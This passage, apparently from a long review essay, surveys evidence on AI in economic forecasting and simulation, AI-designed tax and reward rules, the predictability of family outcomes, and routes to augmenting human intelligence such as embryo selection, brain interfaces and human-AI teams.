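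Another check is to compare models whose training data ends at different times. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 over a period that only GPT-4o's training data could cover. If GPT-4o started outperforming GPT-3.5 just when GPT-3.5's training data ended, memorization would be the likely reason. The study also builds an investment portfolio based only on the AI's recall of past returns, as a baseline for its forecasts.

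*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses language models to study why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021, and accepts that the models' training data includes the outcome. It prompts the models to answer as different kinds of people and looks only at the differences between the answers. If the training data shifts every answer by the same amount, subtracting one answer from another removes the shift. The study acknowledges that this could fail, for example if one description mentions the 1970s and so prompts the model to draw on articles that compare that decade with 2021.

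Some developers have trained language models only on text from before a given date. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) mentions one called DatedGPT. This is a cleaner solution, although training on less text usually produces a weaker model.

Carriero and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a language model forecast inflation more accurately at most horizons than a long-running survey of professional forecasters, but they say that neither this study nor the others they review rules out both leaks. The only fully convincing test is to forecast events that have not happened yet, which is slow. A model whose training ended two years ago can be tested on only eight quarters of output data.

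### Simulating firms and households

An agent-based model starts from the individual decisions that Hayek thought statistics leave out. A computer simulates many separate firms and households, each following simple rules, and adds up what they do. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the whole Austrian economy, with millions of agents and firms in 64 industries. In each simulated quarter, the agents estimate growth and inflation from recent figures. They then produce, hire, borrow, and search for goods to buy, and the model updates everyone's accounts.

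Critics say that such models have so many adjustable numbers that they can reproduce any pattern. To answer this, Poledna and colleagues took most of their model's numbers directly from national accounts, tax rules and business records, then tested the model on later data. They started it from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the results.

The agent-based model's apparent accuracy depends on the baseline. Its error for output three years ahead was 49% lower than that of a vector autoregression, a standard model that predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them. But the vector autoregression was an unusually poor baseline. A much simpler rule, which predicts output growth from its latest value alone, had about half as much error and did slightly better than the agent-based model. None of these differences in output forecasts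 was statistically significant. A conventional model like those central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead to best meet their goals, also did no better than the simple rule on output.

Matching the standard models is still an achievement, because earlier agent-based models could seldom forecast at all, and this one can also forecast which industries will grow or shrink. But it had the benefit of revised data, and the test period fell between the financial crisis and the pandemic, so it didn't include the kind of upheaval in which a detailed simulation should have the biggest advantage.

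Doyne Farmer, a physicist who turned to economics, has argued for agent-based models for many years. In 2009 he and Duncan Foley compared the task to climate modelling and called it "a huge undertaking", as quoted in the slides *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*. Since then Farmer and several colleagues have added housing markets and other features to Poledna's model. They write in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) that in some cases such models have now matched or outperformed standard ones at forecasting.

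The strongest part of Farmer's case is that a simulation can show how a shock spreads from one industry to the next, which a model that tracks only economy-wide totals can't. Simulation also partly addresses Lucas's criticism, because simulated households respond when a tax or a price changes. But researchers took the rules for these responses from past behaviour, and a new policy may change those rules too.

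### The Fragile Families Challenge

Machine learning ought to be better suited to predicting what happens to families than to national economies, because there are millions of families but each economy has only one history. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict what happens to families. The contest used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and the children, and visited homes to test and measure the children. The contest data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from the child's birth to the age of nine.

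Teams had to predict six outcomes at the time the child was 15: school grades, perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The organisers gave teams the outcomes for half of the families and withheld the rest for them to predict.

The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for always being exactly right. Among 160 teams, the best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means a typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average would give, so an error of 0.70 grade points would fall to about 0.63.

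The baseline used just four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a similar one, measured when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many of the teams.

### Missing measurements, chance or weak methods

Weak methods don't seem to be the main reason. The teams used many different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than the best prediction was to the actual outcomes. The teams also failed on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades. Combining the predictions improved them only slightly.

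However, all the teams had too few examples, with outcomes for only about 2,100 families. The dataset had nearly 13,000 variables, which form some 84 million pairs. If the important causes were interactions between two or three variables, no method could have reliably identified them from so few families. The contest therefore shows how well anyone could predict the outcomes from that dataset, but not whether the outcomes are unpredictable.

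Many measurements were also missing. The organisers removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and most of the data stopped six years before the outcomes. In those six years a parent may fall ill, a factory may close, or a child may meet a good teacher. Such an event counts as chance or as a missing measurement depending on when someone makes the forecast. Nobody could have known about the factory closing when the child was nine, but a survey at 14 would have recorded it. Some outcomes may have a prediction horizon, as weather does, and be predictable one year ahead but not six.

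The outcomes were self-reported. If people's answers a week apart correlated at only 0.8, no model could get an R² above 0.8. That limit is far above 0.2, so reporting errors of this size would explain only a small part of the failure.

Salganik and colleagues point out that researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data and believed they had learned a great deal about children's lives, yet nobody could use the data to predict those lives well. Social scientists may understand less than they think. Or, as with earthquakes, they may understand the causes without being able to predict individual cases, such as which family a landlord will evict.

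### What would show that the ceilings can rise

Optimists can reply that these results come from old data and mostly old models. Governments and companies now record card payments, job adverts, wages and shipments within days. A capable AI could combine these records, detect a fall in orders before it appears in the official figures, and survey firms about their plans. A calculation once seemed to rule out forecasting the weather by learning from past records, but it turned out to be wrong.

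The reply is reasonable, but the comparison with weather supports it less than it seems to. Faster data let a forecaster see where the economy is now, which should help most with forecasts of the next few months. They help less with events a year away that depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

For economies, the most convincing result would be a set of forecasts for many countries, published in advance and scored against both professional forecasts and a simple rule. With 63 countries and recessions in 12% of years, five years would give about 38 recessions, although they would come in clusters because countries often slump together. At their past rate, professional forecasters would predict one of them by April of the year before. An AI that predicted a dozen, with few false alarms, would do something no one has managed so far. The scoring would also have to allow for forecasts that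 turn out wrong because people acted on them, since a government that believed a forecast of recession might cut taxes and prevent it.

For individual lives, researchers could repeat the Fragile Families Challenge twice, first giving today's AI the same data the original teams had and then adding new measurements or many more families. If scores rose sharply in the first round, the original teams had missed patterns in the data, which would be direct evidence that the field had lacked better thinking. A rise only in the second round would mean that the field had been short of data.

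## Experiments with simulated people and AI-designed economic policy

Economists could learn faster if they could experiment on economies as biochemists do on cells. They can run small trials, but a central bank can't raise interest rates in a random half of a country's towns, and no government would cause a recession to study it. Small trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale. Giving cash to 1,000 families won't change a city's rents, for example, but giving it to every family might. AI could help in two ways. Language models could stand in for the participants, and a learning program could test huge numbers of policies in a simulated economy. So far, simulated people often respond in the same direction as real people, but their responses vary too little from one to another. AI has designed rules that real players preferred, but only in small games.

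### Language models as experimental subjects

Economic theorists often work out what a perfectly rational person would do. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose asking a language model instead. A researcher gives the model some money, information and preferences, describes a situation, and records what it chooses. They expect human-like answers because developers train the models to respond as people would, and the training text includes many discussions of prices, wages and bargains. That text also includes published social science, so a model might repeat the result of a famous experiment from memory.

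In one test, Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question from a 1986 survey, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% of the survey respondents had called this unfair or very unfair. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer as someone with one of six political views, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. Simulated socialists objected more than simulated libertarians, and bigger increases drew more objections. The pattern held when the researchers translated the question into ten languages or replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday.

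But nobody recorded the politics of the people in the original survey, so the researchers can't tell which mixture of simulated people should reproduce the 82%. In about half of the combinations of price and political view, GPT-4 also gave the same answer all 100 times, whereas a hundred real conservatives, for example, would probably give more varied answers.

Horton and colleagues mainly recommend simulations as inexpensive pilot studies that could show which wording or price matters before anyone pays real participants. They say the results still need to be confirmed with people. All three have a financial interest in a company that provides software for such simulations.

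### Predicting many experiments

A match with one well-known experiment is weak evidence, so other researchers have tested models on many experiments at once. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on Americans. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. They were at least as accurate for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, which it could not have memorised. They were less accurate for a separate set of very large studies, some of them field experiments. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

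Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, predicts individual choices. They built it by further training one of Meta's Llama models on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices in some tasks after the researchers changed the story or the structure.

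Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions, and on some tasks Centaur still predicted people's choices well. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. That is a serious weakness for simulating a new policy, because the simulated people would learn about the policy from a new instruction.

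*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared 11 language models with people on nine experiments about managing stock, bidding in auctions, forecasting demand and similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each model reproduced the original findings, such as that sellers set a higher minimum price when there are more bidders. One of the best models, Alibaba's Qwen-72B, reproduced seven of the nine findings. A smaller version failed to reproduce six.

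The models did worst where several participants had to interpret one another's behaviour. In one experiment, customers decide in turn whether to buy a product that may be worthless, and some may know its true value. A long wait is then a good sign, because earlier customers have bought the product, and a short wait is a bad one. No model recognised both signs. GPT-4 recognised only the bad one and DeepSeek only the good one. In the Beer Game, only two of the 11 models reproduced the benefit of sharing information. Economies consist largely of people reacting to one another, so these failures matter more than the models' successes at simulating a single decision-maker.

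### The right average with the wrong spread

Even when the models reproduced a finding, their answers usually varied less than people's. For Meta's LLaMA-70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the gap between simulated and human answers in four of the nine experiments.

An invented example shows why this matters. A government wants to help families with less than £500 in savings. Ten real families have £100, £200, £300, £400, £900, £1,100, £1,500, £1,700, £1,800 and £2,000, which averages £1,000. A simulation also gives an average of £1,000, but all ten of its families have between £900 and £1,100. The government then considers paying every family £250, and all of them save it:

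| | Average savings | Families below £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, before the payment | £1,000 | 4 |
| Real, after the payment | £1,250 | 2 |
| Simulated, before the payment | £1,000 | 0 |
| Simulated, after the payment | £1,250 | 0 |

The simulation gets both averages and the £250 effect exactly right. But in the simulation no family needs help and the payment lifts nobody over the threshold, while in reality the payment would lift two families over it. Many real policies involve thresholds like this, including tax brackets, benefit limits and the point at which a bank fails.

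Researchers can widen the spread of a model's answers by raising its temperature, a setting that makes the answers more random. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting such settings often brought the answers closer to people's. But randomness doesn't reproduce lasting differences between people. A family with £100 this month will probably still be poor next month, whereas a simulated family with random savings may not be. Asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning first changed its average answer more than the spread, and sometimes made the answers less like people's. Zhang and colleagues tested no models built for long reasoning. Newer models of that kind might do better, but a model that reasons well might also be less like the people it is supposed to imitate.

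### Markets with and without bubbles

Asset markets test this directly, because people in laboratory markets reliably pay far more for shares than they are worth. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with 19 human markets. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash earned 0.7 a period, the same as the average payment on a share.

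Each model played in three markets, with 20 copies of itself as the traders. Taking the square root of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report gives the typical distance between the price and 14:

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| People (average of the human markets) | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
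| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

Henning and colleagues classed GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large as closest to the human pattern, but their bubbles were far smaller than people's. GPT-3.5's prices rose but did not crash. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a modest bubble in the third.

The researchers conclude that language models should not replace people in such experiments, even in pilots, the main use that Horton and colleagues propose. The disagreement depends partly on the pilot's purpose. A simulation could reveal a confusing instruction, but an economist who used GPT-4o to check whether a market design causes bubbles would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

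A study of price expectations is more encouraging. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had groups of six agents forecast a price for 50 rounds, with the average forecast determining the price. In one kind of market, higher forecasts push the price up, as with shares or houses:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

In the other kind, they push it down, as when farmers who expect a high price plant too much:

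price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

Both formulas also include a little random noise. In either market, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is about 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price in the first market is about 69.5, so the mistaken forecast nearly comes true. In the second market the price is about 50.5, and the forecasters discover their mistake at once.

People in the second kind of market settle near 60 within about ten rounds. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 took about 25. In the first kind, people follow trends and prices swing widely. Both models also followed trends there. GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings, but GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60.

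The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the models varied less than people did, and GPT-3.5 strayed far from the correct price while a stronger model stayed near it. But Henning and colleagues measured the size of the bubbles, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mainly tested whether the models behaved differently in the two kinds of market, as people do. The tasks also differ. Henning's traders knew that each share would end up worth 14, so a model could work out the right price and keep trading at it. Del Rio-Chanona's forecasters had to guess what the others would say, and in the first kind of market they do better by following a trend while everyone else does.

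The forecasting results also depended on the settings. GPT-4's forecasts stabilized only when the researchers showed it its own reasoning from at least the last three rounds. They could identify the best setting because they had human results to compare with, which they would not have for an untried policy.

### Designing the rules

Economists also design rules, such as auctions and taxes, that lead self-interested people to a good outcome. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of how AI is used for this, describes a case that supports the optimists. Theorists worked out more than 40 years ago how a seller can earn the most from auctioning a single item, but the problem with two bidders and two items is still only partly solved. A neural network called RegretNet finds the best design where theorists have proved which one is best, and it earns more than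 earlier designs in some cases where they haven't. Interactions between items had kept theorists from a full solution, and a learning program made progress without any new measurements.

Tax policy is harder because people may change how much they work in response. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. More skilled agents earn more per house. Each agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to maximize the benefit of its after-tax income minus the effort of working. Another network, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the agents. It is not given the agents' skill levels.

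The planner learns to maximise a score, such as total money multiplied by a measure of equality that runs from 0 to 1. For two people, the measure is 1 minus the gap between them divided by their total. If they have 90 and 10 coins, the score is 100 × 0.2, or 20. A tax that discouraged some work but left them with 50 and 30 would raise the score to 80 × 0.75, or 60. A planner scored only on total money would reject the same tax.

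The agents and the planner learn at the same time, so each keeps changing the problem the other faces. To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes, then introduced taxes gradually, and rewarded some randomness so that neither side settled on a strategy too early. Less skilled agents learned to sell materials to skilled builders, and some agents learned to move income between tax years to pay less tax.

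The planner's main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates based on the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy where the formula is known to be best, the planner found the same answer. In one version of the building game with four agents, it beat the formula by 12% on the score that combines money and equality, and by 8% on a measure of the agents' welfare.

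### A rule that players voted for

The agents in Zheng's simulation are rational, but people often aren't. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues therefore started with human data in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round of their game, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same smaller amount, or 10 in the equal version. Everyone decides how much to put in a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them.

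If the others get 2 coins each and everyone contributes all their coins, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. Splitting it equally gives each player 6.4, so the rich player loses 3.6 and has good reason to stop contributing. Splitting it in proportion to contributions gives the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each, which keeps the rich player contributing but widens the gap between them.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier games, and trained an AI to design a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. Then new groups of real people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again:

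| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule that AI designed for rational simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won | 62.4% |

The winning rule mostly rewarded people according to the fraction of their own coins they gave, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It had no reliable advantage over its closest rival, the third in the table, when the starting amounts were most unequal.

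The fourth comparison matters most for the AI Economist. The rule designed for rational players took too much from the rich player, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules did equally well. So designing for rational agents can work in some conditions and fail in others, and only the experiment with people showed which conditions those were.

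### From a game to an economy

Zheng and colleagues say that their method escapes the Lucas critique, but it does so only for the responses that the simulation allows. Its agents can move income between years, but they can't hide it, emigrate or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the AI's tax rules depends on the absence of such responses and on the researchers' choice of welfare measure.

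The planner's tax rates are also a reason for caution. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the original study produced rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues themselves say nobody should apply their conclusions to the real world.

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, tested the AI's tax rule with people recruited online. In simulation, the rule had beaten the Saez formula on the balance of money and equality, the score the AI was built to maximise. With real players, the two scored about the same, though the AI's rule did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

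Koster's rule has better evidence, because thousands of new players tried it. But they played for less than half an hour, could not leave for another group, and learned the rule from experience without knowing that an AI had designed it. People who live under a tax for years can hire accountants to reduce what they owe. Tacchetti and colleagues add that players who know their behaviour will train the next rule may act differently to get a rule they like. A rule can also shift a whole group from one stable pattern to another, as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one. Networks that imitate past behaviour won't predict such a shift.

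The problem is also circular, because a designer needs a good model of how people behave under a new rule but can only collect that data by using the rule. One group of researchers dealt with this by starting from a random rule, recording how people played and voted, training a better rule on the results, and repeating. After about seven rounds, people preferred the resulting rule to strong ones that researchers had devised. This method works when a round takes half an hour, but it would take about seven years if each round were a tax year.

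Rules like these still lack field evidence. In June 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues described the research as largely at a "proof-of-concept stage" and not ready for use on sensitive matters such as redistribution. Economists have designed rules by hand that work in practice for matching kidneys to patients and children to schools, where the organiser controls most of what participants can do. AI-designed rules will probably succeed first in similar settings, such as online marketplaces, which can assign different rules to different groups of customers and see the results within weeks.

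## Evidence on augmenting human intelligence

Instead of handing more research to AI, people could try to become better at it themselves. They could do this through biology, brain interfaces or software, which are at very different stages:

| Route | What exists in 2026 | What people only propose |
|---|---|---|
| Biological enhancement | Some US clinics rank embryos by predicted intelligence | Many rounds of selection in the laboratory; editing many genes at once |
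| Brain interfaces | Implants that let some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer | Implants that help healthy people reason, or that link several brains |
| Working with software | Simulations, databases and language models, which scientists already use | Teams that reliably beat both the person and the AI on most research tasks |

### Whether more able people discover more

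The best evidence that intelligence leads to discovery comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). Since the 1970s, it has followed more than 5,000 Americans who took the SAT, a college entrance exam, at about age 12 and scored in the top 1% for their age.

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed up 1,650 mathematically precocious people four decades after they were identified. The group had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, or about 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents per person, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university.

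Differences within the top 1% also mattered. SMPY researchers grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree and found that, within each group, those with higher maths scores as children were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, so their advantage didn't come only from earning higher degrees. Among 320 participants with scores in the top 0.01%, 44% earned doctorates, compared with about 2% of the general population. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) found similar results in a separate group of 259 equally gifted children identified by Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

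The tenure figures are less impressive. In the Duke group, 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university, almost the same share as in SMPY's much less selective group. But the Duke group was about ten years younger, so more of them may have got tenure later.

These are correlations, and high scorers may have had other advantages, such as richer parents or special courses. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, also stress spatial ability and an interest in investigating things. A person's success also doesn't necessarily speed up a field, since universities have a limited number of tenured posts and a brilliant chemist may patent something a rival would have found a year later.

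SMPY provides little evidence about minds beyond the human range. On the usual IQ scale, the top 1% begins at about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156, so the study mostly compares people about 20 points apart. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* also found no levelling off in how well genes predict ability, even among people with unusually high genetic scores, but they too were within the human range. IQ ranks people against one another, so an IQ of 300 has no clear meaning, and nobody can extend the trend to it.

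### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and can test a few cells from each embryo. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants to predict a trait. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain over choosing at random is

gain in IQ points = 15 × *m* × √(*R*²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *R*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, and the formula halves it because siblings share much of their DNA. The number *m* is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos is expected to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

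In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated what embryo selection might achieve with a perfect predictor. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings and found that the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. This corresponds to an *R*² of 50%.

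Actual predictors are much weaker. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic, puts *R*² at 4.9% for the scores then available and 14% for the best possible score of this kind. The formula gives these gains:

| Embryos | Perfect predictor (50%) | Critic's upper limit (14%) | Available score (4.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
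| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

The developers of a newer commercial predictor report results that imply a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos, or about 6 without a correction for the unreliability of short intelligence tests. The lower figure is close to the critic's limit. The developers have kept the algorithm secret, so other scientists can't check how well it predicts.

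Real parents would gain less than the table suggests, because they rarely have ten healthy embryos and the best one may not survive to birth. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that a 2016 score worth about 3 points in theory would have yielded only 0.4 to 0.7 points in two groups of IVF patients. The outcome for any one child is also very uncertain. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that when researchers tested height predictions in 28 large families, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven.

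Small gains could still matter for science because they have a larger effect at the extremes. If selection raised a group's average IQ by 6 points without changing the spread, the share above 145 would rise about 3.5 times, from 0.13% to 0.47%. Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for this. If 10% did, the country would have about a quarter more people above 145.

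But they would arrive late. A child conceived in late 2026 will be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate around 2055 and run a laboratory in the 2060s.

### Larger genetic changes

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects from iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, so a dozen could fit into six years. The resulting child would still need an ordinary childhood and education.

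Biologists have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but the full procedure in humans is only a proposal. Gwern guessed that it would cost between $1 million and $100 million and require fundamental breakthroughs. The final embryos might be barely related to the parents. Another proposal is to edit many genes at once. Anomaly expects embryo selection to matter more in the near term, and says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that such editing "may be quite a few years away".

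Large changes are also scientifically riskier than choosing among sibling embryos. Polygenic scores come from people within the normal range, so nobody knows whether they would predict anything far outside it. In one study described in the critic's essay, the variants associated with higher IQ when children carried them tended to be associated with lower IQ when only the parents did. This odd result is most likely due to an unknown bias in the data. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) adds that variants linked to higher IQ may raise the risk of Parkinson's disease, and that the few cells a clinic tests may not match the rest of the embryo.

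Ishii objects on ethical grounds that parents may expect too much, treat children as products, and stigmatise people with less desirable traits, which could encourage a return to eugenics. But parents already try to improve their children's prospects through schooling, and about half of the Americans in the surveys Ishii cites accepted selection for intelligence. Using polygenic scores to choose embryos is illegal in the UK but allowed in the US.

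### Enlarging working memory

If people can relate only about four variables at once, a larger working memory might help. Someone who could relate eight two-valued variables could compare 256 combinations at once, instead of the 16 that four variables allow. A biologist with this ability might notice a five-gene interaction that others would miss, and the modeller whom MacLeod and Nersessian observed could have built larger networks in her head.

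But even this mind could hold far fewer than 20 interacting genes at once, so it would still need notation and computers. A bigger memory also doesn't supply a missing idea, such as the one many students needed to solve the department store problem.

Training hasn't produced such a mind either. In a popular exercise called the n-back, a person watches a sequence of letters or positions and says whether each one matches the one shown *n* steps earlier. A 2008 study by Jaeggi and colleagues reported that this improved reasoning as well as memory. But in 2016 Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme reviewed 87 publications and found that people improved at the trained task and similar ones, with no convincing evidence of gains in intelligence when the comparison group also did some kind of training.

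### Brain interfaces

So far, brain interfaces have restored lost abilities. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute using electrodes that detected her attempts to talk. This was a large improvement for her, but still slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute. A faster connection to a computer wouldn't obviously help a healthy biochemist, who can already read a result faster than she can work out what it means.

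An implant that improved thinking itself would be more relevant. The closest result is a 2018 experiment in which researchers stimulated the memory regions of a few epilepsy patients with patterns based on their own brain activity. The patients' scores on picture-memory tests rose by about a third. But they already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had memory problems, so the experiment doesn't show that an implant would help a healthy scientist. Remembering pictures is also much simpler than relating variables. Companies would have to show a benefit large enough to justify brain surgery on healthy people.

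### People working with AI

Scientists who use AI publish more papers, but that doesn't show whether they reason better with it than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, and did better on creative tasks, such as writing.

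Two of their examples show how much depends on whether people or AI do better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The bird experts could probably tell when the AI was wrong, while the people judging reviews were barely better than chance and sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

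Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a case in which people improved on an AI that was slightly better than they were. They had 69 participants in a classroom manage a shop's stock in three games based on real sales data. A standard formula suggested how much to order, and in some games a language model also gave advice and explained its reasoning. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever having stock left over, which is practically impossible:

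| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| The language model, which saw the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw both suggestions | 0.534 |

People added most when they made every decision themselves, and they did so by noticing what the model missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as on their way. The model often used that count, while people treated the orders as lost and bought more. People also reacted to sudden changes in demand and allowed for the seasons when selling a blazer.

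The distribution of scores shows that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the game, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. The average therefore didn't rise only because weak players copied the model and strong ones ignored it. But the study covered only three games, and it used the fast models that AI companies offer alongside stronger ones. A better model might detect the lost orders without the player's help.

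### When a team beats its best member

A person and an AI working together can beat the better of the two only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them is right. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 decisions right and a person gets 70, including 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. They then disagree on 34 decisions: 22 where the AI is right and 12 where the person is. If the person always knew which answer was right, the team would get 92 right. If they tossed a coin each time they disagreed, they would get about 75, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, they must pick the right answer in more than 22 of the 34 disagreements, or about 65%.

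Improving on an AI's answers gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the person answers 70, including three of the five the AI gets wrong, the person has to settle more than 90% of their disagreements correctly to do better than the AI alone. This happened in chess, where people working with programs could beat the programs alone in the mid-2000s but now add little or nothing.

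People may keep a role in research for longer because they have information that models haven't been given, such as which instrument has been giving odd readings all week. That advantage would shrink if laboratories recorded more of what their staff notice.

### Augmentation compared with AGI

| | Speed | Cost | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | No effect on research before about 2050 | About $3,500 for ten embryos in 2016, on top of IVF | One child at a time |
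| Brain interfaces | Unknown for healthy people | Brain surgery for each user | One patient at a time |
| People working with AI | Already in use | Low for each user | Limited by the number of trained people |
| AGI | Depends on when someone builds it | Unknown to build; each copy needs computing power | Copies could run in parallel |

AGI would be much easier to scale than human enhancement because developers could copy a system that had learned biochemistry, while every enhanced child would have to learn it from the beginning. Enhanced biochemists and AI systems would still need the same laboratories, so both could have to wait for equipment.

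Augmenting human intelligence seems more likely than AI to keep discoveries understandable, because at least one person would follow the reasoning. But if an enhanced biochemist found a pattern that required holding eight variables in mind, her colleagues would have as much trouble following her as they would an AI. She would have to break the pattern into steps or invent a notation for it, and an AI might be able to do that too. People who work with AI can also use a correct answer without understanding it. The players who saw the model's written reasoning could check it against what they knew about blazers and missing deliveries, but a scientist using a neural network's prediction often has no reasoning to check.
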